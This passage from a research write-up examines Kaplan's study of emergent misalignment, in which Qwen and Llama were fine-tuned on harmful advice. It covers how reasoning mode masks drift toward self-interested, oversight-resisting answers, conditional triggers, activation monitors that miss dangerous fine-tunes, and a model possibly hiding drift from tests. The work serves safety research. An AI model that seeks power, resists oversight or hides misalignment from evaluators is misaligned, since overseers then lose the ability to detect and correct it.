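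To allow for this, Kaplan resampled whole stems, drawing 30 at random from the original 30 with repeats allowed, keeping all the answers to each, and recalculating the drift. The spread of the results over 10,000 repetitions gave the interval. Resampling individual answers would have made the intervals too narrow. For example, Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, tripled after allowing for the shared passages.

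Betley and colleagues' best-known evaluation has eight questions, so Kaplan argues that it provides only eight independent observations, no matter how many answers a researcher collects. Kaplan is right when the conclusion is about misalignment in general, though more answers still reduce what Wang calls prediction noise.

### Drift with reasoning on and off

The table shows how self-interest changed relative to the 0% model. The last two columns give the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that Kaplan kept out of training.

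| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen on | Harmful medical answers, Qwen off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the training appeared to have little effect on Qwen until harmful answers made up nearly all of the training data. The same weights drifted steadily further as the dose grew when reasoning was off. At a 75% dose, the drift was 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 with it off. The medical answers followed the same pattern on different questions, and Llama, which has no reasoning mode, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off.

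A small amount of reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished, and the drift fell from 20.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots seemed to reduce the drift less, from 22.9 points with no reasoning to 14.9 in the same run. But the difference between dots and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

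One possible explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning made every version of Qwen more aligned, including the 0% model, which rose from 87.8% to 96.6%, and rates near 100% leave less room for differences. The odds of an aligned answer give a rough estimate of how much this could explain. With reasoning off, the 75% dose divided those odds by about 5.3. The same reduction with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate from 96.6% to about 84%, a drift of 12 points. The measured drift was 1.2 points, so the ceiling could account for much of the difference in drift between the two settings, but not all of it.

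Kaplan suggests two further explanations. The training answers contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. The model's original safety training may also have more influence when the model reasons before answering. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, report that training a reasoning model on ordinary question-and-answer data can damage its written reasoning while its answers stay plausible. Their result doesn't show which explanation is right for Qwen. Kaplan proposes repeating the experiment with reasoning included in the training answers.

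The model showed little sign of reasoning toward bad conclusions and then concealing them. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in less than 2% of cases at every dose tested. At the 100% dose, when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the reasoning was usually aligned and the answer was not.

The 1.2-point result also leaves out unfinished answers, which Kaplan's software discarded before asking again, up to three times. The original Qwen almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering, but the 0% model did so at least once on 30% of the questions and the 100% model on 40%. In the experiment that cut reasoning off and made the model answer, the 75% dose still produced a detectable drift of 4.4 points after as many as 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so discarding the longest attempts probably hid some of the drift.

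### What a finding of no drift rules out

The 95% interval around the 1.2-point drift runs from −3.2 to +1.4, so the drift is not statistically significant. The lack of significance alone doesn't show that the drift is small, and the same is true for the meaningless prefixes in *DRIFTLENS*.

An equivalence bound gives the largest drift that remains plausible. Kaplan takes the 90% interval, from −2.9 to +0.9, and finds the smallest range centered on zero that contains it, which is ±2.9 points. The interval is 90% because the claim combines two tests, one that the true drift isn't below −2.9 and one that it isn't above +2.9, each with a 5% chance of error. The result supports the claim that, with reasoning on, the 75% dose changed self-interest by less than about 3 points compared with correct advice.

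A nonsignificant result doesn't necessarily rule out a large drift. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the drift of 4.7 points wasn't significant either, but the equivalence bound is 9.2, which leaves open a change three times as large as the other result does.

The bound of 2.9 covers only sampling error. The 75% and 0% models ran on different servers, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. In the worst case, sampling error and the server difference would add up to almost 6 points, more than the 5 points Kaplan uses as a reference for a negligible change. A second model trained on the same 75% data with a different random seed had a bound of 4.3.

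The 5-point reference guided the planning, but Kaplan did not fix it as a formal criterion before measuring. In the earlier study, Kaplan set the limit in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. Someone who chooses a limit afterward can always find one that the result satisfies. Publishing the bound reduces this problem, because readers can compare it with their own limit.

An equivalence bound also applies only to the setting tested. At the 75% dose, the model's answers hardly changed with reasoning on, but they changed by 30 points with reasoning off. Asking 100 times as many questions with reasoning on would have tightened the bound but still given the mistaken impression that the training had hardly changed the model.

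Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) found a similar effect without changing the reasoning setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data, the misaligned share rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

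An ordinary topic can trigger misaligned answers. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data that was 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes and otherwise harmless, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

Some models give more unsafe answers with reasoning on than with it off. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes of Qwen3 tested. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion model, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), reasoning left the usual refusal decision unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it did change the decision, it mostly replaced too much compliance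 with too much refusal, or the reverse. An evaluator therefore can't rely on testing only the setting that seems more revealing. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) tests both, scores a model by its worse setting and reports the gap in safety between them.

A drift score can also be near zero because it leaves out the behavior that changed. In another experiment, Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the unmodified Qwen's conversation instead of training the model on them. Its self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, with an equivalence bound of 2.5. But the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none after the correct exchanges. The share of aligned answers counts only the questions the model answered.

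### Internal readings of the fine-tuned models

To see whether the weights had changed in a way that the answers didn't show, Kaplan also measured the models' activations. The method comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, and covers seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction). For each trait, they gave the original model 30 questions under instructions that expressed the trait and again under instructions that contradicted it. As with the Assistant Axis, subtracting one set's average activations from the other's gives a direction $d$. The reading for a fine-tuned model is how far its average activations on 115 neutral prompts have moved along that direction:

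$$\Delta s = (\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}})\cdot d$$

Kaplan measured how far each reading had shifted from the 0% model and reported it as a percentage of the shift at the 100% dose. Qwen's power-seeking reading was 20% at the 25% dose, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. With reasoning off, the drift in its self-interest answers was also 71% of its full size at the 75% dose. Kaplan took the readings from the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and with reasoning off. They are therefore good evidence that the weights had changed, but they don't predict what the model will answer after reasoning.

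The matching 71% is weaker evidence that the reading measures power-seeking in particular, because any two quantities that rise steadily with the dose will follow similar curves. At the 75% dose, the honesty reading had reached 66% of its full shift, the confidence reading 58% and the corrigibility reading 56%.

Fine-tuning Qwen on only correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as replacing all of that advice with harmful advice did, but it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. The reading is therefore sensitive to fine-tuning but not specific to harm, or in Campbell and Fiske's terms, it has poor discriminant validity. A company that compared its fine-tuned model with the original could see a large shift in "power-seeking" after entirely harmless training. The reading is informative about harm only when the fine-tuned model is compared with a matched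 harmless fine-tune.

Nghiem and colleagues found the same problem with their own control. They trained models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. Harmless training moved the seven traits, in total, 72% as much as dangerous training did for Llama and 65% as much for Qwen. They warn against treating the traits as separate measures of behavior.

The pattern across all seven traits was more specific. Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. On the sports data, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. In their main test, a monitor built on the alignment traits missed 1.8% of dangerous versions, while one built on seven directions for style and similar qualities, such as verbosity, formality and humor, missed 36.9%. This is evidence that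 the alignment readings capture more than a change in style. However, the monitor needs examples of harmful training to learn from. When they applied it unchanged to a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version. Refitting it on that model's own data reduced the misses to 16.4%.

Estimating the noise in these readings requires repeating the training run. Resampling the 115 prompts changed Kaplan's readings by only 1% to 3% of the full shift. Training again on the same data with a different random seed changed the power-seeking reading by 16% and the confidence reading by 22%, so error bars based only on the prompts would have been far too narrow.

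### Length, hedging and the choice of questions

Kaplan controlled for length and tone only in the training data for an additional test with financial advice, where another model wrote prudent answers to match the risky ones. Risky advice still lowered Llama's aligned rate on self-interest by 41.2 points relative to prudent advice. Qwen's rate with reasoning on fell by 6.1 points, but the drop was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded answers that took no position. The Llama result makes it unlikely that longer or blunter training answers caused the drift, although the two sets of answers may differ in other aspects of style because they came from different models.

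The study didn't control the length or style of the answers that the judge labeled. Length is probably a minor concern, because the judge chose among categories and length had little effect on the safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. Hedging is a more serious concern, because on self-interest questions an answer that neither seeks nor declines the extra resource counts as not aligned, and so does conditional acceptance of oversight. Training that only made a model more noncommittal would therefore count as drift. Reporting the rates of seeking, hedging and declining separately would show how much of the 30 points came from each. Hedging probably doesn't explain the whole change, because harmful medical answers rose from 0% to 42% at the same dose.

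A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the same answers from 1 to 7, and its ratings also showed no drift at the 75% dose with reasoning on. This adds little support because 97% of the 0% model's answers already had the top rating. With reasoning off, where the ratings had room to change, the judge's average rating fell by 1.74 points at the same dose.

The questions also look like tests. Two judges rated how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average was 6 out of 7. Kaplan found essentially no correlation between how test-like a self-interest stem looked and how much the answers to it drifted. That is mildly reassuring, but if nearly all the questions look like tests, the correlation can't show how the models would answer ones that don't. It also can't rule out that a model hides its drift on purpose, which the study didn't test.

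Kaplan is the sole author, wrote or approved every stem, and decided which answers counted as aligned. To check the judge, an AI assistant labeled 60 answers and Kaplan labeled 20 of them. The judge agreed with these labels 96% of the time when an answer took a clear position, but the study had no second human reviewer. Most people would probably accept that a model should let its operator stop it, but there is more room to disagree about whether a request for more memory or access exceeds "what the task needs." Another researcher could test how much the results depend on Kaplan's choices by writing 30 new self-interest stems and running them on the same models.

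Drift may appear at a different dose in other models. Both models are small, and most doses had only one training run. The jump between 75% and 90% with reasoning on is based on single runs at 90%, 95% and 99%, though these agree with one another and with two runs at 100%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was more severe in larger ones. A larger model might therefore drift at a lower dose, or might show less of the change when reasoning is on.
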